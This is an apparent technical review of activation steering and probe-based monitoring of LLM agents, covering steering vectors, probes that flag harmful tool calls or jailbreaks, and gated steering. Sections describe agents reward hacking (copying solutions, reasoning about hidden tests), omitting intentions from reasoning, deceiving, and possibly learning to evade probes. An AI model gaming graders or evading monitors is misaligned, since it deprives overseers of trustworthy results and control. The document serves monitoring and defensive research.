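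hᵢ' = hᵢ + α · max(0, w · hᵢ + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b form a small probe that uses the activation to set how much of z to add. Training fits all three so that the steered model imitates the prompted model's activations or its text.

The table shows the percentage of the time that four models followed formatting instructions. In the steered columns, the models received no written instruction, and the training objective was to imitate the prompted text.

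| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Learned strength, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Learned strength, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

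At one layer, the learned strengths recovered 74 to 102 per cent of the improvement from the written instruction. The constant vector recovered at most 22 per cent, and almost nothing in three of the models. The researchers fixed α at 1 for both methods, so a better choice of α might have improved the constant vector's result.

Constant vectors did much better when the researchers added one at every layer. For Mistral-7B, they beat the learned strengths. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the vectors' effect to the appropriate tokens. So the difference between tokens explains much of why steering at a single layer fails, but it doesn't rule out constant vectors.

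The researchers also steered models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and compared methods at equal coherence, as scored by another language model. When they steered one layer of Llama-3.2-3B and trained on activations, the learned strengths reached a trait score of 91.1, compared with 79.3 for the constant vector. This fits the idea that a fixed strength overshoots at some tokens, although the test didn't measure overshooting directly.

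Learning the steering strength doesn't always work. For several formatting instructions, training the model to match the prompted activations barely reduced the error, which suggests that steering along a single direction can't reproduce the prompt's effect at any strength. The method also needs training and a prompt that already works, so it takes more effort than subtracting averages and can't help much where prompting fails.

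### Directions that predict a property but don't control it

A probe can find a direction that correlates with a property but doesn't cause it. In one case from the previous section, a probe separated two kinds of heading perfectly, but its direction was a poor steering vector.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) looked for a direction that would make a model's answers more accurate. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. On logic puzzles, a probe on the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, predicted with an AUC of 0.758 whether the answer would be right. The model's confidence in its tokens had an AUC of only 0.515, although simple facts about the puzzle's difficulty accounted for much of the difference.

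Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including a probe's weights, the difference between average activations on successful and unsuccessful answers, the gradient of a probe's score, and three small trained networks. None consistently increased the number of correct answers. The last of these networks was trained by RL, and its reward rose during training. On 12 new tasks with four attempts each, the model got 23 of 48 attempts right (47.9 per cent) when steered by this network, 22 (45.8 per cent) when steered in a random direction, and 21 (43.8 per cent) without steering.

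One of Kirin's later checks suggests why steering might not work here even though the probe can read the activations. In a second set of puzzles, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right one higher 76 per cent of the time when the wrong answer came earlier in its text, but only 52 per cent of the time otherwise. The probe may mostly detect that the model is about to answer too soon. Pushing activations along the probe's direction wouldn't necessarily supply the missing reasoning.

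However, the steering experiments are weak evidence. Many used only 6 to 12 tasks, and the steering strengths were at most 0.02, which Kirin says may have been too small. The steering directions also came from older probes, not the one with an AUC of 0.758. Kirin notes that Sun and colleagues improved results on long problems by steering along the path activations take during reasoning. So the study shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that correctness can be steered, but it doesn't show that steering correctness is impossible.

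The risk-taking study provides stronger evidence. Besides the two games, Kocielnik and colleagues gave the models two questionnaires, one about personality and one about willingness to take risks. They built some vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people and others from the models' own choices in the games, then compared each with random vectors:

| Source of the vector | Clear effect on questionnaire answers | Clear effect on choices in the games |
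|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of traits | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices | weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |

Raising the steering strength didn't make the trait vectors change behaviour. The directions that changed questionnaire answers were nearly perpendicular to those that changed choices, and removing their overlap preserved 92 to 102 per cent of the effects the researchers checked. When the researchers combined one vector of each kind with opposite signs, the model reported one change in its appetite for risk but its choices changed in the opposite direction in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

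A developer therefore can't rely on an agent's own answers to confirm that steering has made it more careful. A description of a careful person may also be a worse source for the vector than examples of the agent's own careful and careless choices. The study measured single decisions in simple games, so it doesn't show whether the same split appears when an agent works through a long task.

### New prompts and new models

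Developers usually build a vector with one set of prompts and use it with others. Tan and colleagues tested how well vectors carry over by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without these instructions mostly stayed easy to steer with them, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. On average, though, the vectors worked less well with the new prompts.

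Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved alike. This correlation was weak, but it points to a problem, because developers often want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

The evidence on new models is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that mostly the same datasets were steerable in both their models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, and concluded that steerability depends mainly on the dataset. But a correlation between rankings doesn't show that a given vector is strong enough in both models, and two models are a small sample. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many showed no improvement and some got worse. Their three methods didn't include the difference-of-averages vectors that Tan and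 colleagues used, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Gong and colleagues' method for steering tool calls also worked less well in some models than in others.

### What to check before using a vector

The developer should check the effect on each test input as well as the average, and record how many inputs show the opposite of the intended effect, how many decisions change, and whether the failures share a topic, length or answer format. Even if none of 100 random inputs shows the opposite effect, the true share could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent.

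Each result also needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers. Adding any large enough vector changes a model's output, so a change from the unsteered model proves little about the chosen direction. Kocielnik and colleagues used eight random vectors per model and counted an effect as clear only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random vectors' average. The vectors from the models' own choices had a median effect on behaviour of 42 standard deviations, while the trait vectors had medians below 1.

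These two checks take little compute for a single decision. Testing 500 inputs at seven strengths with one real and eight random vectors takes 31,500 forward passes and no generated text. Checking for side effects takes more, because the steered agent has to complete tasks unrelated to the target behaviour. An exam such as MMLU isn't enough, since it can't reveal malformed tool calls.

The test prompts should include system prompts and user requests that the developer didn't use to build the vector, especially ones that discourage the intended behaviour. If the vector is meant to make an agent ask before deleting files, one test should have a user who tells the agent to hurry and stop asking.

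Developers need to repeat all of these tests when the model changes, because a steering vector comes from one particular set of weights. Rebuilding the vector takes little compute, but they also have to search again for the layer and strength, and rerun the full tasks.

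## What can a probe detect before an agent acts?

By the time an agent has written a tool call, its model has computed activations for every token of the task, the earlier tool results and the call. A probe turns some of these activations into a score, such as the probability that the call is wrong or dangerous. The score affects the agent's behaviour only if other software uses it to block the call or send it to a reviewer, make the agent try again, or switch on steering.

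### Training a probe and setting its threshold

Developers usually build a probe in five steps:

1. Collect episodes and label each step, for example 1 for a harmful tool call and 0 for a harmless one.
2. Run the model over each episode up to the chosen token and record the activation h at one layer.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that bring p = σ(w · h + b) as close as possible to 1 on harmful steps and to 0 on harmless ones. This procedure is logistic regression.
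4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at other layers and keep the layer that works best on examples left out of the fitting.
5. Choose a threshold τ on further held-out examples, and raise an alarm whenever p exceeds τ.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A step with the activation (1.5, 0.5) gives w · h + b = 1.5, so p = 0.82. A step with (0.5, 1) gives −1, so p = 0.27. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the first step, and a threshold of 0.9 flags neither. A real probe has thousands of weights and is sometimes trained on only a few hundred examples, so it can fit the training labels by chance. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit this.

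The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on held-out data. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. They weighted a false alarm on a legitimate security question less heavily than a missed attack.

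### What a probe can read at different moments

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), probes applied before a reasoning model's first reasoning token predicted whether it would eventually call a tool. They were right over 90 per cent of the time in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Accuracy then dropped significantly while the model reasoned, so probing later isn't always better.

The signal is also spread across the network. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained probes at many layers and token positions to predict whether the model would call a tool. In nearly every model, probes across large regions of these layers and positions reached a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If both outcomes are equally common and both kinds of error equally frequent, 0.4 means 70 per cent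 accuracy. The signal was strongest in late layers and near the end of the text.

These probes predict what the model will do, but they don't assess whether it is a good idea. A probe can check a call's arguments only after the model has written them. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* therefore reads the activation at the call's last token, before any software executes the call. That activation can draw on the whole request and the finished call.

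In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built two probes for each of two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They took recorded function-calling episodes from an Nvidia dataset, cut each one just before a step, and averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens. One probe predicts whether the step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the upcoming call carries low, medium or high risk.

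The labels limit what these two probes can detect. The tool label comes from the action in the recorded episode, so the probe predicts what the task required, which may differ from what the model is about to do. A monitor could use that difference to pause an agent that is about to answer without a tool it needs. The risk labels come from groups of keywords, with lookups mostly labelled low risk, and logins, external messages and dangerous commands labelled high risk. A keyword rule could produce much the same label once the agent has written its call, so the probe's main advantage here is an earlier warning.

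Tatsat and Shater trained their probes on sparse autoencoder features, which let a reviewer see which features triggered an alert. In their tests, a probe on raw activations predicted better. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found the reverse, so both are worth trying.

### Combining scores over a long transcript

An agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the developer has to combine the probe's scores for those tokens into a single score. Suppose that in a transcript of 1,000 tokens, the agent plans a theft in ten consecutive tokens, which each score 6, and the rest score −2. The average is −1.92, so a probe that raises an alarm above zero misses the plan. The maximum is 6, which catches it, but the maximum would also be 6 if a single harmless token scored 6 by accident. Averaging over every window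 of ten tokens and taking the highest average gives 6 for the plan and −1.2 for the single harmless token.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues compared these designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. In these long prompts, a request for help with an attack appeared before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. They also had another Gemini model rewrite short attacks as stories. All figures are percentages.

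| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Maximum over tokens | 0.4 | 7.8 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
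| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

The simple linear probe missed 13.7 per cent of short attacks and almost all long ones. The windowed probe fixed most of the failure on long attacks without training on long prompts, which would have cost 22 times as much. No design detected the rewritten attacks well.

In the paper's results, a variant of the windowed probe has a weighted error of 2.50 per cent, slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.04 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 2.21, although the paper claims that this variant outperforms all the language models. The probes are competitive mainly because they cost less.

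In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a model's output could cause serious harm, such as those about medical emergencies. Probes that used every token, rather than a window of tokens, worked best because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. A command to delete a database may be visible in a few tokens, but whether the user authorised it may depend on something said much earlier.

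### How probes compare with a second model

The usual alternative to a probe is to have another language model read the transcript. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications per token, while a monitor with 8 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. The probe needs so few because the agent's model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that the language models did, and McKenzie and colleagues found a roughly million-fold difference.

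McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the test sets came from other sources, including medical notes, chatbot conversations and requests that involved tools. The probes' average AUC across the test sets was above 0.91, about as good as that of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

The probes did less well when the threshold allowed a false positive rate of only 1 per cent. The best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

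*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, gives a less favourable estimate of linear probes. The researchers tried to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model. The monitored model's final layer, fine-tuned as a detector, did better than separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

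Activations can be harder to extract in practice because of optimisations in the programs that serve large models. The interpretability company Goodfire had to modify one such program for *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*. For coding agents that run on closed models, *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* proposes running an open model over the finished code and probing its activations. The extra model has to process all the code, so the probe loses most of its compute advantage over an ordinary language-model monitor, and the activations contain no information about how the agent arrived at its code.

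### Why most alarms can be false

A probe with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful calls are rare. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 tool calls, 100 of which are harmful, and a probe has 90 per cent recall (it catches 90 per cent of harmful calls) and a false positive rate of 1 per cent:

- true alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alarms: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999
- share of alarms that are right: 90 / 1,089 = 8 per cent

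On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless calls, 99 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be right. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets like this, which is reasonable for comparing probes but gives little indication of how many of a deployed probe's alarms would be false. If the probe in the example above had the 43 per cent recall of their probe, only 4 per cent of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right at 90 per cent recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent.

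A monitor that uses more compute can check the probe's alarms. It would read 1,089 calls instead of 100,000, about 99 per cent fewer. If it also had 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the probe's, both would flag about 91 calls, 81 of them correctly. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the two monitors may well misclassify the same calls.

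The second monitor can't catch the ten harmful calls that the probe missed. A developer can lower the probe's threshold to miss fewer, since a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing. Even with a false positive rate of 20 per cent, the second monitor would check about 20,000 calls, a fifth of the total.

Kramár and colleagues' system uses two thresholds to accept prompts with a low probe score, reject those with a high score, and send the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When 8 per cent of prompts went to Flash, the system's error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. A combined system could also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap at most settings, so the evidence is much stronger for the saving than for the gain in accuracy.

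McKenzie and colleagues instead send the cases closest to the median score to the language model and average the two scores. In one comparison, using the language model on 40 per cent of cases worked as well as using it on all of them. This rule suits their balanced test sets, where the median lies near the boundary between high and low stakes. It would work badly in the example with 100,000 calls. If only one call in a thousand is harmful, the median call is harmless, and the rule would send the language model calls that there is no reason to suspect.

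### Catching an agent that games its grader

Reward hacking is different because it can be very common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) counted reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of rollouts from three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks. The examples include copying a remembered solution instead of solving the problem as instructed, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. An agent can do the last two and still solve the task honestly, so the count may include rollouts that many developers wouldn't call cheating.

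Goodfire found its direction by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The company then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated the direction. One described computer makers that design machines to do well on a speed test, and another described an image program that hid information it would need later. Neither passage is about code written by an agent, which is some evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure in general rather than a coding style.

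According to Goodfire, the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. That would be valuable, because an agent can leave its intentions out of that reasoning. But Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its claim about missed hacks depends heavily on how it decided which rollouts were hacks.

False alarms matter less here than with rare harmful calls. If half of all rollouts involve hacking and a probe has 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate, about 99 per cent of its alarms will be correct. During RL post-training, a developer could use the alarms to stop a rollout early or find a broken task that encourages cheating before training on it further. Early stopping looks feasible. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* scored every token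 with classifiers on sparse autoencoder features and found that the signal of hacking often appears early and persists throughout the reasoning.

### Does the probe learn the right thing?

A probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the label. If every harmful training example contains the word "emergency", the probe may detect that word rather than harm. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but changed its rating when they removed the word "emergency". Approving language could also make the probe miss a real danger, as in a prompt about "responsible money laundering".

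The simplest control is to train a text classifier on the same labels. McKenzie and colleagues used one that only counts words, and removed training examples that it could classify from a few telling words. A developer can also ask the monitored model for the label directly. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* found this a reasonable baseline, although probes beat it substantially when they had enough training data. If either control does as well as the probe, the probe may still be worth using for its low cost, but it provides no information beyond what is in the text.

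Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used pairs of inputs that contained the same unfinished true statement and differed only in the system prompt, which told the model to be either honest or deceptive. The probe read activations only at the statement's tokens, so it couldn't directly read the word "deceptive" in the system prompt. This control is partial because activations at later tokens carry information about earlier ones, so the probe may have detected an instruction to deceive instead of an intention to do so.

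Testing on different data helps distinguish these possibilities. Bajwa and Poesio trained five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of three behaviours. The table gives the best AUC in each test.

| Behaviour | New examples like the training data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, when only the context differs | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Deception, when the answers differ | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | 0.774 |
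| Sycophancy | 0.976 | 0.879 |

In the first deception test, the honest and deceptive answers were again identical, and the probes transferred almost perfectly. In the second, the model played characters with a reason to lie, and its answers were true or false. A developer who ran only the first test would have thought the problem was solved. The sycophancy test changed the topic to maths but kept the same template, so 0.879 may also overstate the probe's performance.

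Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models would do better. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, scored 0.964 on the role-playing test with a 70-billion-parameter model. But size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On one high-stakes test set, Bajwa and Poesio's attention probe scored 0.755, while McKenzie and colleagues' probe scored about 0.96. When McKenzie and colleagues varied only model size, their average AUC rose from 0.887 at 8 billion parameters to 0.916 at 70 billion. Differences in training data and method must account for some of the rest.

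Synthetic training data raises the same problem, since a model asked to write examples tends to write obvious ones. Real examples are the best remedy, and a developer may not need many. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the results, and with more examples the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. However, GPT-4o had labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for what counts as high-stakes. The researchers labelled some examples by hand, and the human labels mostly matched GPT-4o's.

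Test episodes for an agent probe should use tasks and tools that don't appear in the training episodes. Steps from one episode share most of their text, so a random split of steps would put near-copies in both the training and test sets. None of these controls covers an agent that has learned to avoid detection. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of new papers, notes that the probe systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind target misuse by users and don't address models that learn during RL to evade a probe. That risk grows if developers use probes as a training reward.

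### What an alarm should set off

Blocking every flagged call in the example with 100,000 calls would stop 90 harmful calls and 999 harmless ones. Having a person review every alarm would take 91 hours at five minutes each. Having the agent retry takes little compute, but it may write the same call again. Tatsat and Shater propose matching the response to the risk, with approval or a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) for the most dangerous calls. Software can sometimes fix the problem automatically. Goodfire built probes that find personal data in messages to an agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten, so that Rakuten can filter it out before further processing.

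The agent could also receive the score and decide for itself. *PaaT* (Probe as a Tool) gives an agent functions it can call during a task to read probes of its own confidence and its likelihood of refusing. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to tool-using agents, this reduced how often agents complied. Adding the same signal to the agents' context when they hadn't asked for it could make them comply more often. When the surrounding software enforced the probe's result, compliance fell by more than half in small models, which had the weakest safety training.

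Enforcing a probe's score seems safer when a mistake would be serious, because an agent that has to ask for its own score may not ask for it or may ignore it. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) removes the separate probe by training models to report facts about their own computation, such as how uncertain they were about the next token. This requires changing the weights, and the developer still has to decide what happens after a worrying report.

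If a probe's alarm triggers steering, the developer may need a separate direction for the steering. For deception and high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected best on unfamiliar data, while a difference of averages steered best. For sycophancy, the reverse was true. The best layers for steering could also come earlier than the best layer for detection. High stakes were easiest to detect at layer 20 and easiest to steer at layers 6 to 10. By the time the probe scores a token, the model has already passed the layers where steering would work, so the software has to start steering at the next token or run the step again.

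## When does it help to let a probe decide when to steer?

Probe-gated steering acts only when a fault seems about to occur, so it should leave unchanged the steps that the agent would have got right anyway. Whether this helps depends on both the steering vector and the probe.

Suppose an agent goes wrong on 100 steps out of 1,000, and steering fixes half of the faulty steps but spoils 10 per cent of the good ones. Constant steering then fixes 50 steps and spoils 90. If a probe triggers steering on 80 per cent of the faulty steps and 10 per cent of the good ones, steering fixes 40 and spoils 9, which makes it worthwhile. But if the vector fixes only 5 per cent of the faulty steps it is applied to, constant steering fixes 5 and spoils 90, while steering with the probe fixes 4 and spoils 9, which is still worse than not steering at all.

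### Steering on a condition

Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering (CAST) in 2024 and used it to control refusals. A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind Your Own Role*. CAST therefore computes a second vector from the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, and uses it to decide whether to steer.

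Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write this kind of steering as

h' = h + α · g(h) · v

where g(h) is a gate between 0 and 1. In CAST, g is 1 if the activation lines up closely enough with the second vector and 0 otherwise. In DSAS, a method from 2025, g is the output of a probe, so a score of 0.3 gives 30 per cent of the full strength.

### How ASA gates a tool call

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, apply a gate to the decision to call a tool. Their system, the Activation Steering Adapter (ASA), works in six steps:

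1. It reads the activation h at the last token of the prompt, at one layer.
2. A linear classifier called the router uses h to assign the request to one of four domains: maths, code, search or translation.
3. A probe for that domain estimates p, the probability that the request needs a tool.
4. ASA mixes two steering vectors, each scaled to length one: the domain's own vector v_d and a general vector v_g. Both are differences between the average activations on requests that need a tool and requests that don't.
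5. The gate is +1 if p is above a threshold τ, −1 if p is below 1 − τ, and 0 otherwise.
6. ASA replaces h with h' = h + gate · α · (v_d + βv_g), where β sets the weight of the general vector, and the model continues from that layer.

With τ = 0.7, ASA would add the vector at p = 0.9, subtract it at p = 0.2 and do nothing at p = 0.6. Subtracting helps because small models both make needless calls and miss necessary ones. ASA steers only once, before the model writes its first token. It reads and steers at the same layer, so the probe's score is available in time to use.

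ASA leaves the language model's weights fixed, and Wang and colleagues describe it as training-free, but the developer still has to fit the router and the probes to labelled requests. The finished parts take up about 20 kilobytes, compared with about 19 megabytes for a rank-16 LoRA.

### What the gate contributed

The main test used Qwen2.5-1.5B on single requests from public datasets. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 96 requests that needed a tool and 96 that didn't, so the table gives them as counts. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of tool calls that were needed.

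| Version | Needed calls made, of 96 | Needless calls, of 96 | F1 | Share of calls with a correct tool name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| ASA | 34 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| ASA without the gate | 35 | 48 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| ASA given the true domain | 34 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gate with the general vector only | 38 | 8 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Gate with the domain vector only | 12 | 21 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
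| Gate with another domain's vector | 41 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Gate with a random vector | 10 | 8 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 56 | 44 | 0.57 | not given |

ASA raised F1 from 0.18 to 0.50 and lowered the false positive rate from 0.15 to 0.05. The gate accounts for most of the drop in false positives. Without it, the model made almost the same number of needed calls, but the false positive rate rose to 0.50.

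The model still missed 62 of the 96 needed calls, a recall of 0.35. Stronger steering didn't help, with recall at 0.36 for α = 3 and 0.35 for α = 4. The model also became less accurate at naming tools, choosing a correct one in 24 of 25 calls without steering and 29 of 39 with it.

The domain vectors contributed little. The general vector alone gave a higher F1 than the full system, and so did a vector from the wrong domain. Using the right domain mainly reduced needless calls and wrong tool names, and each difference was only a few requests. A developer could probably start with one general vector and a gate.

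Rank-16 LoRA had a higher F1, 0.57, but a false positive rate of 0.46. It made 84 errors to ASA's 67, but missed 22 fewer needed calls, so it is the better choice if a missed call is at least 1.8 times as bad as a needless one. These figures count only whether the model tried to call a tool. Of ASA's calls, 27 were needed and also passed every check on format, tool name and arguments, up from 10 without steering. The equivalent figure for LoRA works out at about 22, but the paper's values on this measure for both of its ordinary LoRAs are exactly 0.4 times their precision, which looks more like an estimate than a count. The appendix section that should give LoRA's training settings covers only the metrics, so it is unclear whether better training would have reduced its needless calls.

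The probes detected the need for a tool much more accurately than the steered model acted on it. At the layer ASA used, a probe separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.9996. Part of this accuracy may come from the dataset. Wang and colleagues built it with filtering rules for each domain, so the two kinds of request may also differ in wording. But if the probe is that accurate, a developer could skip the steering. Software could insert the marker that opens a tool call whenever p is high, and leave the model to write the tool's name and arguments. This might recover many of the 62 missed calls, though the model might name the wrong tool more often. None of the paper's baselines does this.

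There are other reasons to be cautious about the preprint's results. It reports a rise in F1 from 0.38 to 0.64 on "Qwen2.5-8B-Instruct", but Qwen2.5 isn't known to come in an 8-billion-parameter size. Some of the relative gains in its table also don't match the table's F1 scores. The gain for Q-LoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen model, is listed as 80 per cent, but its F1 of 0.47 is 158 per cent above the baseline. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ASA raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.80, with the largest gain in maths and none in translation. That result favours ASA because it uses whichever steering strength scored best in each domain after several were tried.

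### A gate on medical reasoning

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct errors that Llama-3.1-8B makes on medical exam questions. Liu targeted what the paper calls overthinking, in which the model answers a question correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer. A probe on finished answers distinguished these errors from others with 71.6 per cent accuracy, not far above the 66.7 per cent from always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 settings for adding fixed vectors, and none reliably improved accuracy on the test questions.

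Liu also tested gates on 300 questions. At every token, a probe estimated the probability that the answer would be correct, and the software steered the model when the estimate was low.

| Condition | Accuracy, per cent | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.0 | | |
| Constant steering | 52.0 | 39 | 63 |
| Steer when the probability is below 0.5 | 57.0 | 37 | 46 |
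| Steer when it is below 0.3 | 61.3 | 35 | 31 |
| Strength scaled by the probe | 62.7 | 45 | 37 |
| Steer below 0.5, along the probe's own direction | 60.3 | 38 | 37 |

Constant steering lowered the score by 8 points. With gates, the change ranged from a 3-point loss to a 2.7-point gain, and no gated result differed significantly from not steering. But the test was small and doesn't rule out a useful effect, since the plausible range for the best gate runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 9.

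One reason was that Liu had trained the probe on the last tokens of finished answers. In the middle of an answer, the probe estimated the probability of success at below 0.5 for 93 per cent of tokens, so a gate with that threshold steered almost constantly. Even with a stricter threshold of 0.3, the gate steered at 61 per cent of tokens.

A better-calibrated probe might not have been enough. In Liu's main experiments, the probe's confidence on a question had no correlation with whether steering helped (r = −0.002). A probe that decides when to steer has to find the cases where steering will improve the outcome, and these may differ from the cases where the model is about to fail.

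The same kind of probe was more useful for deciding when not to answer. When the model declined to answer the 40 per cent of test questions with the lowest probe scores, its accuracy on the rest was 72.3 per cent, 5.5 points higher than on the full set. An agent could hand low-scoring cases to a person or a stronger model.

### A gate that performed no better than chance

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) does the opposite and uses a gate to suspend steering. Reasoning models often stop to check their work, writing "Wait" or "Let me verify", and most of these checks change nothing. Vitenko built a steering vector that makes Qwen3-1.7B continue with its solution instead, and added it at paragraph breaks. On GSM8K's school maths problems, this shortened the output by 45.8 per cent and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, possibly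 because harder problems need more of the checks.

Vitenko tested which checks matter by stopping the model before and after each of 43,539 checks and making it give its current answer. Only 1.8 per cent of the checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another 41 per cent left a right answer unchanged, and in most of the remaining cases the answer was wrong both before and after the check.

At each paragraph break, a probe predicted whether a useful check would start next, with an AUC of 0.84. When the probe's score was in roughly the top 10 per cent, a gate turned steering off for that break and the next three. A second version turned steering off for random blocks of four breaks, so both versions left about 28 per cent of breaks unsteered. On 400 hard maths questions, the gated version scored 86.75 per cent and the random version 87.75 per cent, a difference small enough to be noise.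 The gated version also saved fewer tokens, 20.1 per cent compared with 29.5 per cent for the random version.

The AUC of 0.84 was misleading because useful checks follow only about 0.5 per cent of paragraph breaks. On unseen text, the gate caught 37 per cent of those breaks, but it fired at 10 per cent of all breaks. This implies that it was right only about 2 per cent of the times it fired. Its other firings protected checks the model didn't need, often several in a row.

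The gate preserved twice as many useful checks per attempt as random skipping (0.48 compared with 0.24), but this didn't raise accuracy, which suggests that the labels were imperfect too. A model that loses one chance to correct an error may still find the right answer later in another way.

Without the random version for comparison, the gate might have looked successful, since leaving some breaks unsteered could improve accuracy whichever breaks those are. Developers testing a gate should therefore also test one that fires equally often at random. ASA's paper doesn't include this control, but a random gate couldn't explain its main result, because it would treat both kinds of request alike.

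### Changing how much to steer, and which parts

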